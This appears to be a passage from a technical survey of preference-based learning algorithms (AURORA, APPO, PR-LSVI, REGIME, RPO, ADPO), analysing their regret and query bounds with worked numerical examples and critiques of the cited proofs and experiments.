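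The two query rules respond to different kinds of ignorance. AURORA asks when it doesn't know which action is better, and APPO asks when it doesn't know the size of the lead precisely enough. Suppose that Δ is 0.1, so the theory requires APPO to stop only when it knows the lead to within less than 0.05 either way. For a pair consisting of the two best actions, the rules give these results:

| Possible lead of a over b | AURORA | APPO |
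|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.5 | asks | asks |
| 0.05 to 0.4 | acts | asks |
| −0.03 to 0.03 | asks | acts |

In the middle row, APPO makes a query that cannot change which of the two actions is judged better. In the last row, the true lead must be zero, since Ji and colleagues define Δ as the smallest nonzero difference. Either action is correct, so AURORA's query is wasted.

### Why APPO's unqueried choices are correct

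If 2βΓ is less than Δ, APPO's first action is optimal in every round without a query. Let lead(a) be the true lead of action a over the random second action, and let opt(a) be the optimistic lead. Let a* be the best action and a₁ the one APPO picks. Then, as long as the confidence radius is valid:

- lead(a*) ≤ opt(a*), because optimistic leads are never below the true ones.
- opt(a*) ≤ opt(a₁), because APPO picks the action with the highest optimistic lead.
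- opt(a₁) ≤ lead(a₁) + 2β·u(a₁, b), because the estimate is off by at most β·u, and the optimistic bonus adds another β·u.
- 2β·u(a₁, b) ≤ 2βΓ < Δ, because APPO did not ask.

Together these give lead(a*) − lead(a₁) < Δ. This difference is the loss of APPO's first action. By the definition of the gap, a loss is either zero or at least Δ, so this one is zero.

All of APPO's one-action regret thus comes from rounds in which it makes a query, and the number of those rounds is limited. Suppose it makes Q queries, each about a pair whose uncertainty is above Γ. The squared uncertainties then add up to more than QΓ². A standard result on linear estimation limits that sum to 2d·ln(1 + QL²/(λd)), where L is the largest possible length of a feature difference and λ is a fixed parameter. Since QΓ² grows in proportion to Q and the limit grows only logarithmically, Q can be at most about d/Γ², up to logarithmic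 factors. As in the single-feature case, it takes about 1/Γ² queries to reduce the uncertainty in one direction to Γ, and there are d directions.

The confidence radius β grows as √d, so the condition 2βΓ < Δ requires a Γ of order Δ/√d. Substituting this into d/Γ² gives the bounds in Theorem 5.1 of Ji and colleagues:

regret: Õ(d²/Δ)

queries: Õ(d²/Δ²)

For ten features and a gap of 0.1, these formulas give a regret of 1,000 and a total of 10,000 queries, or about Δ of regret per query. Doubling the number of features quadruples both totals. Halving the gap doubles the regret and quadruples the number of queries.

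The omitted constants are enormous. Suppose rewards differ by at most 1, the link function is logistic with a slope of at least 0.2, and the learner may fail with probability 5%. For ten features and a gap of 0.1, the threshold in Ji and colleagues' proof is about 0.0000075, which gives a limit of about 37 trillion queries. The largest threshold their conditions allow still gives a limit of more than 60 billion. With either threshold, APPO would ask in nearly every round of any realistic run, so a developer who wants to save queries would have to choose Γ by experiment.

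### A missing square root and a redrawn action

Ji and colleagues give two different values of Γ. Lemma A.3, in the appendix, sets it to κΔ/(2dι), where κ is the smallest slope of the link function and ι is a logarithmic factor. Theorem 5.1, in the main text, gives order Δ/√d. With the lemma's value, d/Γ² becomes d³/Δ², which raises the number of queries in the example from 10,000 to 100,000. The regret bound would rise from d²/Δ to d^2.5/Δ, or from 1,000 to about 3,200.

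The theorem's version appears to be the intended one, and the lemma is probably missing a square root sign. The last line of the lemma's proof has 2√d where the lemma has 2d, and the confidence radius grows only as √d, so the condition 2βΓ < Δ does not require a smaller threshold.

The redraw in step 6 is a more serious problem. APPO tests the uncertainty of one pair, then replaces its first action and asks about a different pair. The limit of d/Γ² relies on every queried pair having an uncertainty above Γ. The new pair's uncertainty may be below Γ, and if the policy draws the same action as the random one, the uncertainty is zero and the answer provides no information. Such a query counts towards Q without bringing the learner closer to that limit, so the proof does not cover the algorithm as written.

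Asking about the pair that the learner tested fixes this, because every query then has an uncertainty above Γ and the limit on queries holds. The regret bound also holds. The inequalities in the previous argument show that the tested action loses at most 2β·u in each queried round, and these losses add up to at most order βd/Γ, which is again d²/Δ. The policy and its updates are then unnecessary for the guarantee.

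### If the developer gets the gap wrong

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that APPO requires the value of Δ in advance and suggest a grid search when it is unknown. The search tests several thresholds, and each test uses extra queries. Comparing the results takes further human judgements because regret is not observable.

Assuming too small a gap wastes queries. If the true gap is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.02, the bound on queries is 25 times as high as necessary. Assuming too large a gap can cause lasting mistakes. If the true gap is 0.02 and the developer assumes 0.1, APPO may lose almost 0.1 in every round without a query. Regret can then grow in proportion to T, and the learner never corrects the error because it stops querying such pairs.

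Without any assumption about gaps, the same argument shows that APPO loses less than ε = 2βΓ in each unqueried round, so its regret is at most about εT. Since it makes about d²/ε² queries, this bound equals dT/√Q, which is the T/√Q curve multiplied by the number of features. With ten features, a million rounds and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 queries and a regret of up to about 100,000. The threshold has the same role here as the tolerance in BuFALU. The developer can choose it without knowing Δ, but the regret is no longer constant.

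APPO's constant regret is consistent with the proof that regret and queries must both eventually grow with the logarithm of T, because that proof applies to algorithms whose regret grows slowly on every problem. APPO guarantees slow growth only when the true gap is at least as large as the developer assumed. Its bounds also hold only with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, there is up to a 5% chance that the learner settles on wrong choices and its regret grows in proportion to T. Keeping the average regret low over a long run requires a δ of about 1/T, which puts the logarithm of T back into the bounds. AURORA's guarantee has the same chance of failure, but its formula for β already contains T.

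### Comparing the two algorithms

| | AURORA | APPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | any class of transitive functions that contains the true one | rewards linear in d known features |
| Situations | any order | independent draws from one distribution |
| Asks when | more than one action could be best | the pair's uncertainty is above Γ |
| Must know Δ | no | yes |
| Must know T | yes | no |
| Computation per round | find every action that some remaining function ranks first | fit d weights and score every action |
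| Regret counts | both actions | first action only |
| Regret bound | min(√(ATβ), A²β²E/Δ) | d²/Δ |
| Query bound | min(T, A³β³E²/Δ²) | d²/Δ² |

APPO's main advantage is that its regret bound depends on the number of actions, A, only through a logarithm, which the Õ notation hides. A language model can produce an astronomical number of replies, so any bound that contains A² is useless. Even the logarithm can be noticeable. For replies of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, ln A is about 1,080, and its square root, which enters the bound, is about 33. APPO also has to score every action and draw one uniformly, and neither is practical for replies. Almost every random sequence of tokens is gibberish, so comparing it with a good reply would teach the learner little.

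AURORA poses a different computational difficulty because, to decide whether to ask, the learner must check whether functions in the version space disagree about which action is best. For linear functions, this means solving a standard optimisation problem for each action, but for neural networks no method can guarantee a correct answer. Sekhari and colleagues leave practical implementations to future work.

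Ji and colleagues give the regret bounds as A²d/Δ for AURORA and d²/Δ for APPO, and the query bounds as A³d²/Δ² and d²/Δ², and conclude that they have removed the dependence on A. Their comparison omits AURORA's β, which makes its bounds look better than they are. For linear rewards, β grows in proportion to d, so the full terms are of order A²d³/Δ and A³d⁵/Δ². With two actions, ten features and a gap of 0.1, omitting β reduces AURORA's regret term from 40,000 to 400, which is below APPO's 1,000. Over a million rounds, taking the complete minimum in each of AURORA's bounds gives a regret of about 4,500 and a query in every round.

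The definitions of regret make the published comparison unfair in the opposite direction, because Ji and colleagues leave out the loss from APPO's random second action, which grows in proportion to T. On the recipe website, that loss is 0.25 per round, so counting both actions, as AURORA's definition does, would add 250,000 over a million rounds to the 1,000 that the formula gives for APPO's regret. AURORA's bound holds under either definition, because counting only one of its actions can only lower the total. The two bounds therefore measure different things, although *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) presents APPO's as a further advance on AURORA's.

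Most of APPO's extra loss is avoidable. In an unqueried round, the first action is optimal and the learner requests no comparison, so it could play that action twice, as AURORA does when it has only one candidate. The random action would then lose reward only in queried rounds. If rewards differ by at most 1, the two-action regret would be at most about d²/Δ + d²/Δ², or 11,000 in the example. This bound does not depend on T, but it grows as 1/Δ² when the gap shrinks, while AURORA's gap-dependent term grows only as 1/Δ. Neither paper analyses this change to APPO.

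Both sets of bounds also treat the slope of the link function as a constant. In APPO, a smaller slope widens the confidence radius and lowers the threshold, so regret and queries each grow as the inverse square of the slope. For rewards between −5 and 5, the omitted factor exceeds 480 million. AURORA avoids the problem by assuming that leads lie between −1 and 1, where the slope of the logistic curve is at least about 0.2.

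### Newer work on choosing pairs

Two papers from 2026 address the flat parts of the logistic curve, although their algorithms ask in every round. SI-CDB, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, takes as its first action the one with the highest estimated reward. It then looks for a second action that has a high estimated reward and whose lead or deficit against the first is still in dispute. In symbols, it chooses b to maximise

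estimated reward of b + 2 · (estimated lead of a over b − lowest plausible lead of a over b)

A poor action whose deficit is already well estimated scores badly on both terms, so the learner avoids comparisons with obvious answers. APPO's uniform draw produces such comparisons constantly. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with large errors grows only logarithmically in T, though it may still be exponential in the range of rewards. The main part of the regret depends only polynomially on that range. A query rule based on this method might reduce the huge factor in APPO's query bound, but the paper doesn't offer one.

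GINOP, from Ben Yahmed and colleagues, chooses both actions at once. It picks the pair with the highest sum of the two estimated rewards and the uncertainty about their difference. This uncertainty is zero when an action is paired with itself, so the algorithm chooses such a pair only if the action's estimated lead over every other action is at least as large as the uncertainty about that lead. The action is then the best under every plausible reward function, and the answer to the query would be useless.

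GINOP could therefore use a query rule like AURORA's and skip the query whenever its two actions are the same. This would not change its choices or its regret. If there is a single best action with a positive gap Δ, the number of queries would be limited, because the algorithm picks two different actions only when the width of their dispute is at least Δ/2. Unlike APPO, this version would not need Δ as an input. Ben Yahmed and colleagues do not propose it or prove a bound on queries, and their setting has one fixed set of actions instead of changing situations.

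*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) estimates rewards with a neural network instead of assuming they are linear. Its algorithm, Neural-ADB, chooses which comparisons to collect. After n preference labels, the final policy's largest loss in any situation is at most of order √(d̃/n), where d̃ measures how many features the network effectively uses. Halving this bound takes four times as many labels, as on the T/√Q curve. The bound is smaller than those for earlier algorithms by a factor of about √(d̃·ln n), which is about 30 for d̃ = 100 and n = 10,000.

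Neural-ADB's guarantee covers the policy at the end of data collection but does not bound the reward lost during collection. It suits a developer who pays annotators to judge replies before release, because users never see the poor replies. A service that learns while people use it also needs a bound on regret. None of these three papers gives a better joint bound on regret and queries than AURORA's or APPO's.

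## Algorithms for tasks with many steps

In the problems that AURORA and APPO solve, an action affects only the reward in its own round. When a delivery robot crosses a hospital, however, the turn it takes at one junction determines which corridors it can take next. Theorists describe such a task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the learner is in some *state*, such as a junction, and takes an action. It then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A run of H steps is an *episode*, and the states and actions in it form a *trajectory*. T now stands for the number of episodes, and regret is the difference between the expected total reward of the best policy and that of the learner's policy, summed over all episodes.

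A person can compare two actions at one step or two whole trajectories. For trajectories, the link function turns the difference between the two total rewards into the probability that the person prefers one over the other. One answer therefore covers up to 2H steps, but the learner can't tell from it which steps mattered. If someone prefers a quick run in which the robot bumped a trolley to a slow run without a bump, the learner finds out that the time saved probably outweighed the bump, but not how much either is worth.

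The learner must also find out where its actions lead, which it can do without asking a person. A robot, for example, can try a corridor and see where it ends. Long tasks therefore require counting episodes as well as regret and queries, and a learner may need far more episodes than answers from a person.

In tasks with many steps, knowing which of two outcomes is better is no longer enough to identify the best policy. Suppose one route always takes an acceptable time, while another is equally likely to be very quick or very slow. Give the quick run a reward of 1, the slow run 0 and the acceptable run x. The safe route is better only if x is above 0.5. A person who always picked the better of two runs would give the same answers whether x was 0.3 or 0.7, so no number of comparisons could show which route to choose. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*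 that the best policy can be impossible to identify when answers are this consistent, and also when the learner does not know the link function. The learner can estimate x only because real people sometimes pick the worse run, and do so more often when the two rewards are close.

### Comparing actions inside an episode

Sekhari and colleagues extend AURORA to *imitation learning*, in which a learner tries to do at least as well as an expert. Their algorithm, AURORAE, runs a separate copy of AURORA for each of the H steps in an episode. At each step, that step's copy takes the current state as its situation, proposes two actions and decides whether to ask the expert which is better. The learner then carries out one of the two at random. Each copy acts only once per episode, so the expert could answer all of an episode's queries after the episode ends.

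The expert judges an action by the total reward that would follow if the expert took over immediately afterwards. Sekhari and colleagues assume that two actions at the same step never differ by more than 1 on this measure, however long the episode. Regret is the shortfall from the expert's policy, not from the best possible one. AURORAE's regret bound is AURORA's multiplied by H, the number of steps in an episode, minus an extra term, Adv_T. Its query bound is also AURORA's multiplied by H, because the learner may ask at every step. With ten steps and a million episodes, the worst case is ten million queries.

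The term Adv_T is never negative, and it measures how far the learner can outperform the expert. Suppose the robot passes two junctions in each episode, and the expert always turns left out of habit, earning a reward of 0.6 each time, although turning right would earn 0.8. When AURORAE queries the expert, the expert compares the likely results and tends to prefer the right turn. The learner learns to turn right at both junctions and earns 1.6 per episode against the expert's 1.2, so its regret is −0.4 per episode. DAgger, an older algorithm that copies the expert's actions, would learn to turn left.

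The learner can't find every improvement this way. Turning right at the first junction might help only if the robot also turns right at the second. The expert, who would turn left at the second junction, will then rate the first right turn poorly, so AURORAE gets no feedback that favors trying both right turns.

### Comparing whole episodes: PR-LSVI

Wu and Sun's algorithm, PR-LSVI, learns from comparisons between trajectories. They assume a *linear* decision process, in which both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are linear in d known features of the state and action. The features of a trajectory are the sums of the features of its steps. Each episode goes as follows:

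1. The learner fits the reward weights to all the answers so far by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the weights under which those answers were most probable.
2. It adds random Gaussian noise to the weights, with more noise in directions that its queries have tested less.
3. It plans backwards from the last step, using its records of where actions led in earlier episodes. It adds noise to these estimates of future reward too. The plan gives a policy.
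4. It runs this policy once and the policy from the previous episode once, which gives two trajectories.
5. It draws pairs of reward models from the noisy distribution in step 2 and calculates how far they disagree, on average, about the lead of one trajectory over the other.
6. If the average disagreement is more than ε, it asks a person which trajectory is better. Otherwise it doesn't ask.

The learner records where its actions led in every episode, so it keeps exploring the environment even in episodes without a query. It explores because the noise in steps 2 and 3 occasionally makes an uncertain route look better than it is, and the robot tries it. Earlier algorithms searched for the policy with the highest optimistic value, which no known method can do efficiently for trajectory comparisons, even with a small table of states. PR-LSVI needs only ordinary planning, and under the Bradley-Terry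 model all its steps run in polynomial time if the number of actions is finite.

Comparing the new policy with the previous one has two advantages over the common practice of drawing both trajectories from the same policy. First, as a policy becomes more predictable, two runs of it become more alike, and the learner gains little from comparing them. Second, the proof is simpler. The second policy in each episode is the first policy of the previous episode, so the total regret can be bounded by doubling the bound for the first policies.

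Suppose three sampled reward models estimate one run's lead over another at 0.8, 0.2 and −0.3. The pairwise differences are 0.6, 1.1 and 0.5, which average 0.73, so with ε = 0.5 the learner makes a query. If the estimates are 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, the average difference is only 0.13, and the learner makes no query. If they are 2, 4 and 6, it makes a query even though the same run is ahead under every model. The size of the lead can matter when the learner later has to weigh one risk against another, although answers give little information about leads that large.

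Let u be APPO's measure of uncertainty, calculated from the difference between the two trajectories' features, and let s be the scale of the noise. With Gaussian noise, the average disagreement tested in step 6 is (2/√π)·s·u, or about 1.13su. PR-LSVI therefore makes a query when u is above roughly 0.89ε/s, which is APPO's query rule with a different threshold. Unlike APPO, it queries the same pair that it tested.

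### What PR-LSVI guarantees

Theorem 4.2 of Wu and Sun states that, with high probability and leaving out constants and logarithms, the totals are at most of order

regret: ε·√d·T + d³H^(5/2)γ·√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³

queries: d⁴γ⁴/ε²

The first regret term comes from the episodes in which the learner is slightly uncertain and doesn't ask. The other two terms would remain even if ε were zero. The quantity γ is √(κ + B²), where B is an upper bound on the size of the reward weights and κ is one over the smallest slope of the link function.

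If ε = T^(−β), with β no larger than 1/2, regret grows as T^(1−β) and the number of queries as T^(2β), ignoring factors other than powers of T. Regret R and the number of queries Q are then related by R = T/√Q. With β = 1/4 and a million episodes, ε is about 0.032, regret is about 31,600 and the learner makes about 1,000 queries. These exponents match Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound, so having many steps does not change how the number of queries must grow with T.

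The other factors change a great deal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by up to H, and κ is 2 + e^H + e^(−H). This makes κ about 150 for five steps, 22,000 for ten and 485 million for twenty. The query bound contains γ⁴, which is at least κ². For ten steps, ten features and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 485 trillion queries. The last term of the regret bound exceeds 10^20. Since regret can't exceed 2H per episode, the bound is informative only after about 10^19 episodes. The theorem shows rates of growth but doesn't help in setting a budget.

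If the total reward of an episode never varies by more than 1, κ is only about 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, this limit on reward assumes that people prefer the best possible episode to the worst at most 73% of the time. When people can reliably tell a good episode from a disastrous one, κ is large.

Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose, and for the number of queries it probably is. The counting argument for APPO limits queries to about d divided by the square of the threshold on u. PR-LSVI's threshold is about ε/s, where the noise scale s is of order γ√d, so the same argument gives d²γ²/ε². In the example, this is about 220 million queries instead of 485 trillion. The smaller count is inferred from the algorithm's steps. Wu and Sun do not state it, and it is still far too high to be practical.

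### PbTS: sampling from what remains possible

Wu and Sun's second algorithm, PbTS, does not assume linearity. The learner starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible reward functions and environments, and updates it with new evidence. In each episode it draws one reward function and one environment from the updated distribution, computes the policy that would be best if both were correct, and runs it alongside the previous policy. It asks for a comparison of the two trajectories if the difference between their rewards varies by more than ε, on average, between reward functions drawn from the distribution. The guarantees are averages over problems drawn from the prior, so they do not cover the worst case.

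The number of queries is at most of order

min( κ·√(Tι)·E₁/ε, κ²·ι·E₂/ε² )

where ι is a logarithmic measure of the size of the reward class. E₂ is the usual eluder dimension, which adds up squared differences between functions, and E₁ is a version that adds up absolute differences and is never larger. With ε = T^(−β), the first expression grows as T^(β+1/2) and the second as T^(2β). The second therefore has the better dependence on T and the first has the better dependence on the dimension. Wu and Sun leave open whether one bound could have both advantages.

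The first expression rarely helps. Without the two dimensions, it is the geometric mean of T and the second expression, so it is smaller than the second only when both exceed T, and a learner never makes more than T queries. With the dimensions included, the first expression can be below both T and the second expression only if E₂ is greater than E₁².

PbTS's regret bound depends on how hard the environment is to learn, but its query bound does not. A robot in a larger hospital may therefore lose more reward while it learns the layout, without needing more answers about what people want. The main practical obstacle is that the distribution can rarely be updated exactly. Wu and Sun point to *bootstrapping*, which approximates the distribution by training several models on random resamples of the data.

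### Exploring first and asking afterwards

PR-LSVI and PbTS may call on a person after any episode. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do all the exploring before anyone answers a question. Their algorithm, REGIME, has four stages:

1. The learner explores until it can predict where actions lead.
2. It selects N pairs of policies, each chosen so that the expected features of the two policies differ in directions that the earlier pairs have not covered. It runs each pair once.
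3. People compare the two trajectories in every pair.
4. The learner fits the reward weights to the answers and plans the best policy for them.

REGIME needs order κ²d²/ε² queries, regardless of the number of states, to find a policy within ε of the best, where ε is now the shortfall of the final policy. Zhan and colleagues compare this with an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, which makes a query after every episode and needs order (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² queries for S states and A actions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 features and κ = 5, S²Ad is 100 million and κ²d² is 2,500. REGIME still needs about as many episodes as the earlier algorithm, but about 40,000 times fewer human answers.

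This comparison leaves out the episode length H, which enters REGIME's full query bound as H⁵. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the bound by 32, before counting the growth in κ. Zhan and colleagues also fix N in advance, so REGIME, like Fixed-N in the paid bandit, cannot stop early on an easy problem.

REGIME has no regret bound. The policies in stage 2 are chosen to gather information rather than to earn high reward, so the robot may spend thousands of episodes bumping into trolleys, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a working hospital. However, because the learner chose the trajectories without knowing the reward, the same trajectories can be used to learn several reward functions, such as those of two hospitals with different priorities.

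Zhan and colleagues also consider comparisons between single actions, which avoid the exponential growth of κ. The person judges each action assuming that every later action will be the best possible. In AURORAE, the expert instead assumes that they would act as they usually do. A wrong turn often does little harm if the robot acts perfectly afterwards, so two actions usually differ by much less than two whole trajectories. If actions differ by at most 2 while ten-step trajectories differ by up to 10, one over the smallest slope falls from about 22,000 to about 10. The query bound contains the square of this number, so it falls by a factor of more than five million. This reduction depends on people being able to judge what the best possible later actions would lead to, which is hard in an unfamiliar task.

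### A query rule for ordinary reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning algorithms expect a numerical reward. Wang and colleagues place an interface between such an algorithm and the person. The interface, called P2R, keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far, and it measures every trajectory against one reference trajectory, produced by acting at random at the start. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface does one of three things:

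- If it has already supplied a reward for that trajectory, it returns the same number.
- If all the remaining reward functions roughly agree on the trajectory's lead over the reference, it returns the lead according to any one of them.
- Otherwise, it asks for m comparisons of the trajectory with the reference and converts the share of wins into a reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, winning 60% of the comparisons corresponds to a lead of about 0.41. It then discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

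If the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards, it needs no more episodes than it would with the true rewards. The number of queries is at most of order E²/(α²g²), where E is the eluder dimension of the reward functions, α is the smallest slope of the link function, and g is the error that the algorithm tolerates.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the number of queries does not grow with the number of episodes the algorithm needs, but the interface can still use more queries than episodes because it queries the same pair m times. For a table of S states and A actions, when people compare single steps, their bounds are of order H³SA/ε² for episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) for queries. With 100 states, 5 actions, H = 10 steps and a slope of α = 0.2, the query formula is 1,250 times as large as the episode formula.

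Those repetitions are themselves a weakness. The proof treats the m answers as independent, but a person who sees the same two runs again will probably repeat their first answer, so a developer would need m different people. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rankings of several options. They think it improbable that one evaluator would rank copies of the same two items independently.

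The fixed reference also leads to uninformative questions. A trajectory from random actions is usually poor, so once the robot is competent, its runs beat the reference almost every time, and the comparisons fall on the flat part of the logistic curve. PR-LSVI avoids much of this problem by comparing with the previous policy.

Wang and colleagues suspect that an interface that works with any algorithm unchanged is less efficient than building preferences directly into one algorithm. They therefore also develop P-OMLE, which does the latter and asks for a comparison in every round. Its query bound grows linearly with the eluder dimension of the rewards, while the bound for the same algorithm used through the interface grows with the cube of that dimension. But P-OMLE's bound also depends on how difficult the environment is to learn, because the learner no longer separates exploring from asking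 for comparisons.

### Choosing the most informative comparisons

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines PR-LSVI's use of noise with Wang and colleagues' use of existing algorithms. Its basic method, RPO, fits the reward weights, adds Gaussian noise, and passes the noisy reward to any reinforcement learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for it. RPO then compares one trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy. The method requires rewards to be linear in d features but does not require a linear environment.

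RPO's regret is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithms. It grows with the number of features d as d^(3/2), while PR-LSVI's main term grows as d³. For ten features, these factors are about 32 and 1,000. However, RPO makes a preference query in every round, so Q = T, and κ is still exponential in the largest possible reward difference between two trajectories. Episodes in this setting have no fixed end, and later rewards are discounted. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, the effective length is 10 steps. When the features and weights each have length at most 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can then differ by up to 20, which makes √κ about 22,000.

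A second version of RPO explores without maximizing reward and guarantees only the quality of its final policy. The table compares its query count with those of P2R and REGIME for ten features, κ = 150 and a final shortfall of at most 0.1. The counts omit constants, logarithmic factors and episode length.

| Algorithm | Order of queries | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P2R, linear rewards | κ²d³/ε² | 2.25 billion |
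| REGIME | κ²d²/ε² | 225 million |
| RPO, pure exploration | κd³/ε² | 15 million |

RPO has the lowest count because κ appears in it only once. If κ were below 10, REGIME's count would be lower. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare their result with Zhan and colleagues' total number of trajectories, which includes those collected to learn the environment, so they overstate how many fewer human answers their method needs.

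Work from 2026 on more general problems bounds regret but does not yet bound the number of queries. In *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, Mao, Fan and colleagues prove that regret of order √T is possible for a broad range of reward functions and environments. For linear problems, their regret bound grows in proportion to d.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues try to save queries with a refinement called LRPO-OD. The learner first collects pairs of trajectories without asking about any of them. It measures how much it would know if it had asked about every pair once, and stops collecting when that measure has grown by a chosen factor. It then picks queries one at a time, always taking the pair that adds most to the measure, even if it has picked that pair before. It stops once its queries are as informative as one query about every pair, or once it has made as many queries as there are pairs.

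With a single feature, each query adds the square of the pair's difference in that feature to the measure. Suppose the measure stands at 10 and the learner stops collecting pairs when querying all of them would raise it past 20. It gathers 90 pairs that differ by 0.1 and 10 pairs that differ by 1. Querying all 100 would add 0.9 + 10, raising the measure to 20.9. The learner can instead raise it to 21 with only 11 queries about pairs that differ by 1.

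The measure ignores the shape of the link function, so it ranks the pairs with the largest differences first, even when people's answers about them are easy to predict. The regret guarantee still holds because the factor κ accounts for the flattest part of the link function. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that LRPO-OD's regret is at most a constant factor above RPO's. They do not prove that it makes fewer queries, and Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound implies that no algorithm with regret of order √T can make far fewer queries on every problem.

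They also claim that the methods of Wu and Sun and of Wang and colleagues do not reduce the need for feedback. They overlook the query rules in PR-LSVI, PbTS and P2R, which all skip comparisons when the sampled or remaining reward functions agree.

Their experiments use a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. A program generated the preferences from the simulator's own reward function. Each run had 30 rounds of five trajectory pairs, so RPO made at most 150 queries. All three versions (RPO, the version that collects pairs before asking, and LRPO-OD) performed about as well as the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO trained on the true reward. Over ten runs, LRPO-OD performed best and needed clearly fewer queries than the other two.

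The standard algorithm used about 4.9 million readings of the true reward, while RPO used 150 answers to preference queries. These counts are not directly comparable, because each answer compares two runs of 150 steps. The preference learners also trained for 900 PPO updates, 30 in each of 30 rounds, whereas 4.9 million reward readings correspond to 50 updates. If every update used the same amount of simulation, the preference learners simulated 18 times as many steps. Using more simulation and fewer queries suits a developer with a fast simulator and few annotators.

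Balancing a pole is an easy task, and fatigue or changing standards don't affect the simulated judge's answers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues say that harder tasks and answers from people or language models would be a stronger test. In the pure-exploration version, the final policies were also good and LRPO-OD again needed the fewest queries, but regret was high because the policies performed badly throughout training.

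## Counting queries in language-model training

Ji and colleagues wrote a simpler version of APPO for fine-tuning language models, called ADPO (active direct preference optimisation), because APPO is impractical when the actions are whole replies. ADPO still queries a preference only when the model's uncertainty is high, but it measures uncertainty differently and has no guarantee on regret or the number of queries.

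### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It works backwards from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each reply's probability is its reference probability times e^(η·reward), rescaled. If the model gives a reply the probability π and the reference model gives it π_ref, the model's *implied reward* for that reply is

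(1/η) · ln(π / π_ref)

The rescaling adds the same constant to every reply to a prompt, so the constant cancels in a comparison of two replies. With 1/η = 0.1, a 200-token reply has an implied reward of 1.5 once training has made each token about 8% more probable.

For each labelled pair, DPO subtracts the losing reply's implied reward from the winning reply's and adjusts the model to reduce −ln σ(difference), where σ is the logistic function. This makes the winning reply more probable relative to the losing one. The language model serves as both the reward model and the policy.

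### How ADPO decides whether to ask

ADPO works through a dataset in which each prompt has two finished replies. For each pair, it compares the absolute difference between the replies' implied rewards with a threshold Γ.

- If the difference is below Γ, ADPO asks which reply is better and trains on the answer.
- If the difference is Γ or more, ADPO trains as if the reply with the higher implied reward had won. This substitute for an answer is a *pseudo-label*.

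The paper's formula for this rule, equation 6.2, swaps the two cases. It requests a label when the difference is large, whereas the surrounding text says that the model should label a pair itself when it is confident. The results match the text, because the number of queries rose from 16,000 to 43,000 as Γ rose from 1.0 to 1.8, and the printed rule would have made it fall. The printed rule would also prevent any training. The model starts as a copy of the reference model, so every implied reward is zero and every difference is below Γ. The predicted label would be the sign of zero, which is zero, so no labels would be requested and the model would learn nothing.

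Ji and colleagues set Γ to 1.5 in their main experiment. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 1.5 means the better reply wins 82% of the time. If the model's predictions are accurate, as many as 18% of the pseudo-labels near the threshold will disagree with the answer a query would have produced.

Those disagreements limit the model's confidence. At a difference of 1.5, a real answer that agrees with the model widens the difference with a force of 0.18, and one that disagrees narrows it with a force of 0.82. If 82% of real answers agree, the two effects cancel on average. A pseudo-label always agrees, so it always widens the difference and makes the model more confident without teaching it anything about people's preferences.

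ADPO also lacks APPO's measure of uncertainty, which falls for a pair as the algorithm collects answers about similar pairs. ADPO uses only the model's current estimate. That estimate can be large after very little relevant training, in which case ADPO skips a question whose answer might have corrected the model. When two replies are equally good, ADPO queries them however much the model has learned. It also doesn't choose the replies, which are already in the dataset. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of APPO does not apply to ADPO.

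### The Zephyr experiment

Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on a 7-billion-parameter version of Zephyr that had been trained on example conversations but not yet on preferences. Each run went once through a dataset of about 62,000 pairs of replies. Standard DPO used every label, while ADPO used about 32,000. ADPO's average score on six public tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness was 59.01, compared with 58.66 for DPO.

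ADPO's whole advantage over DPO in the six-test average comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. ADPO scored 45.52 on it and DPO 41.88, a difference of 3.64 that adds 0.61 to ADPO's lead in the average. On the other five tests, ADPO averaged 61.70 and DPO 62.01, which reduces that lead by 0.26.

The same calculation for the other runs gives a clear pattern:

| Training | Queries | TruthfulQA | Other five tests | All six |
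|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 0 | 40.36 | 60.68 | 57.29 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.0 | 16,000 | 48.41 | 60.06 | 58.12 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.3 | 24,000 | 47.56 | 60.80 | 58.59 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.5 | 32,000 | 45.52 | 61.70 | 59.01 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.8 | 43,000 | 43.20 | 61.92 | 58.80 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 41.41 | 62.04 | 58.60 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 41.88 | 62.01 | 58.66 |

As ADPO makes more queries, its TruthfulQA score falls and its average on the other five tests rises. With 16,000 queries, it scored lower on those five than the model did before any preference training. Most of that loss was in school mathematics, where the score fell from 27.90 to 20.39. The overall average is highest at Γ = 1.5 because the two trends balance there, so the best threshold would differ for a different mix of tests.

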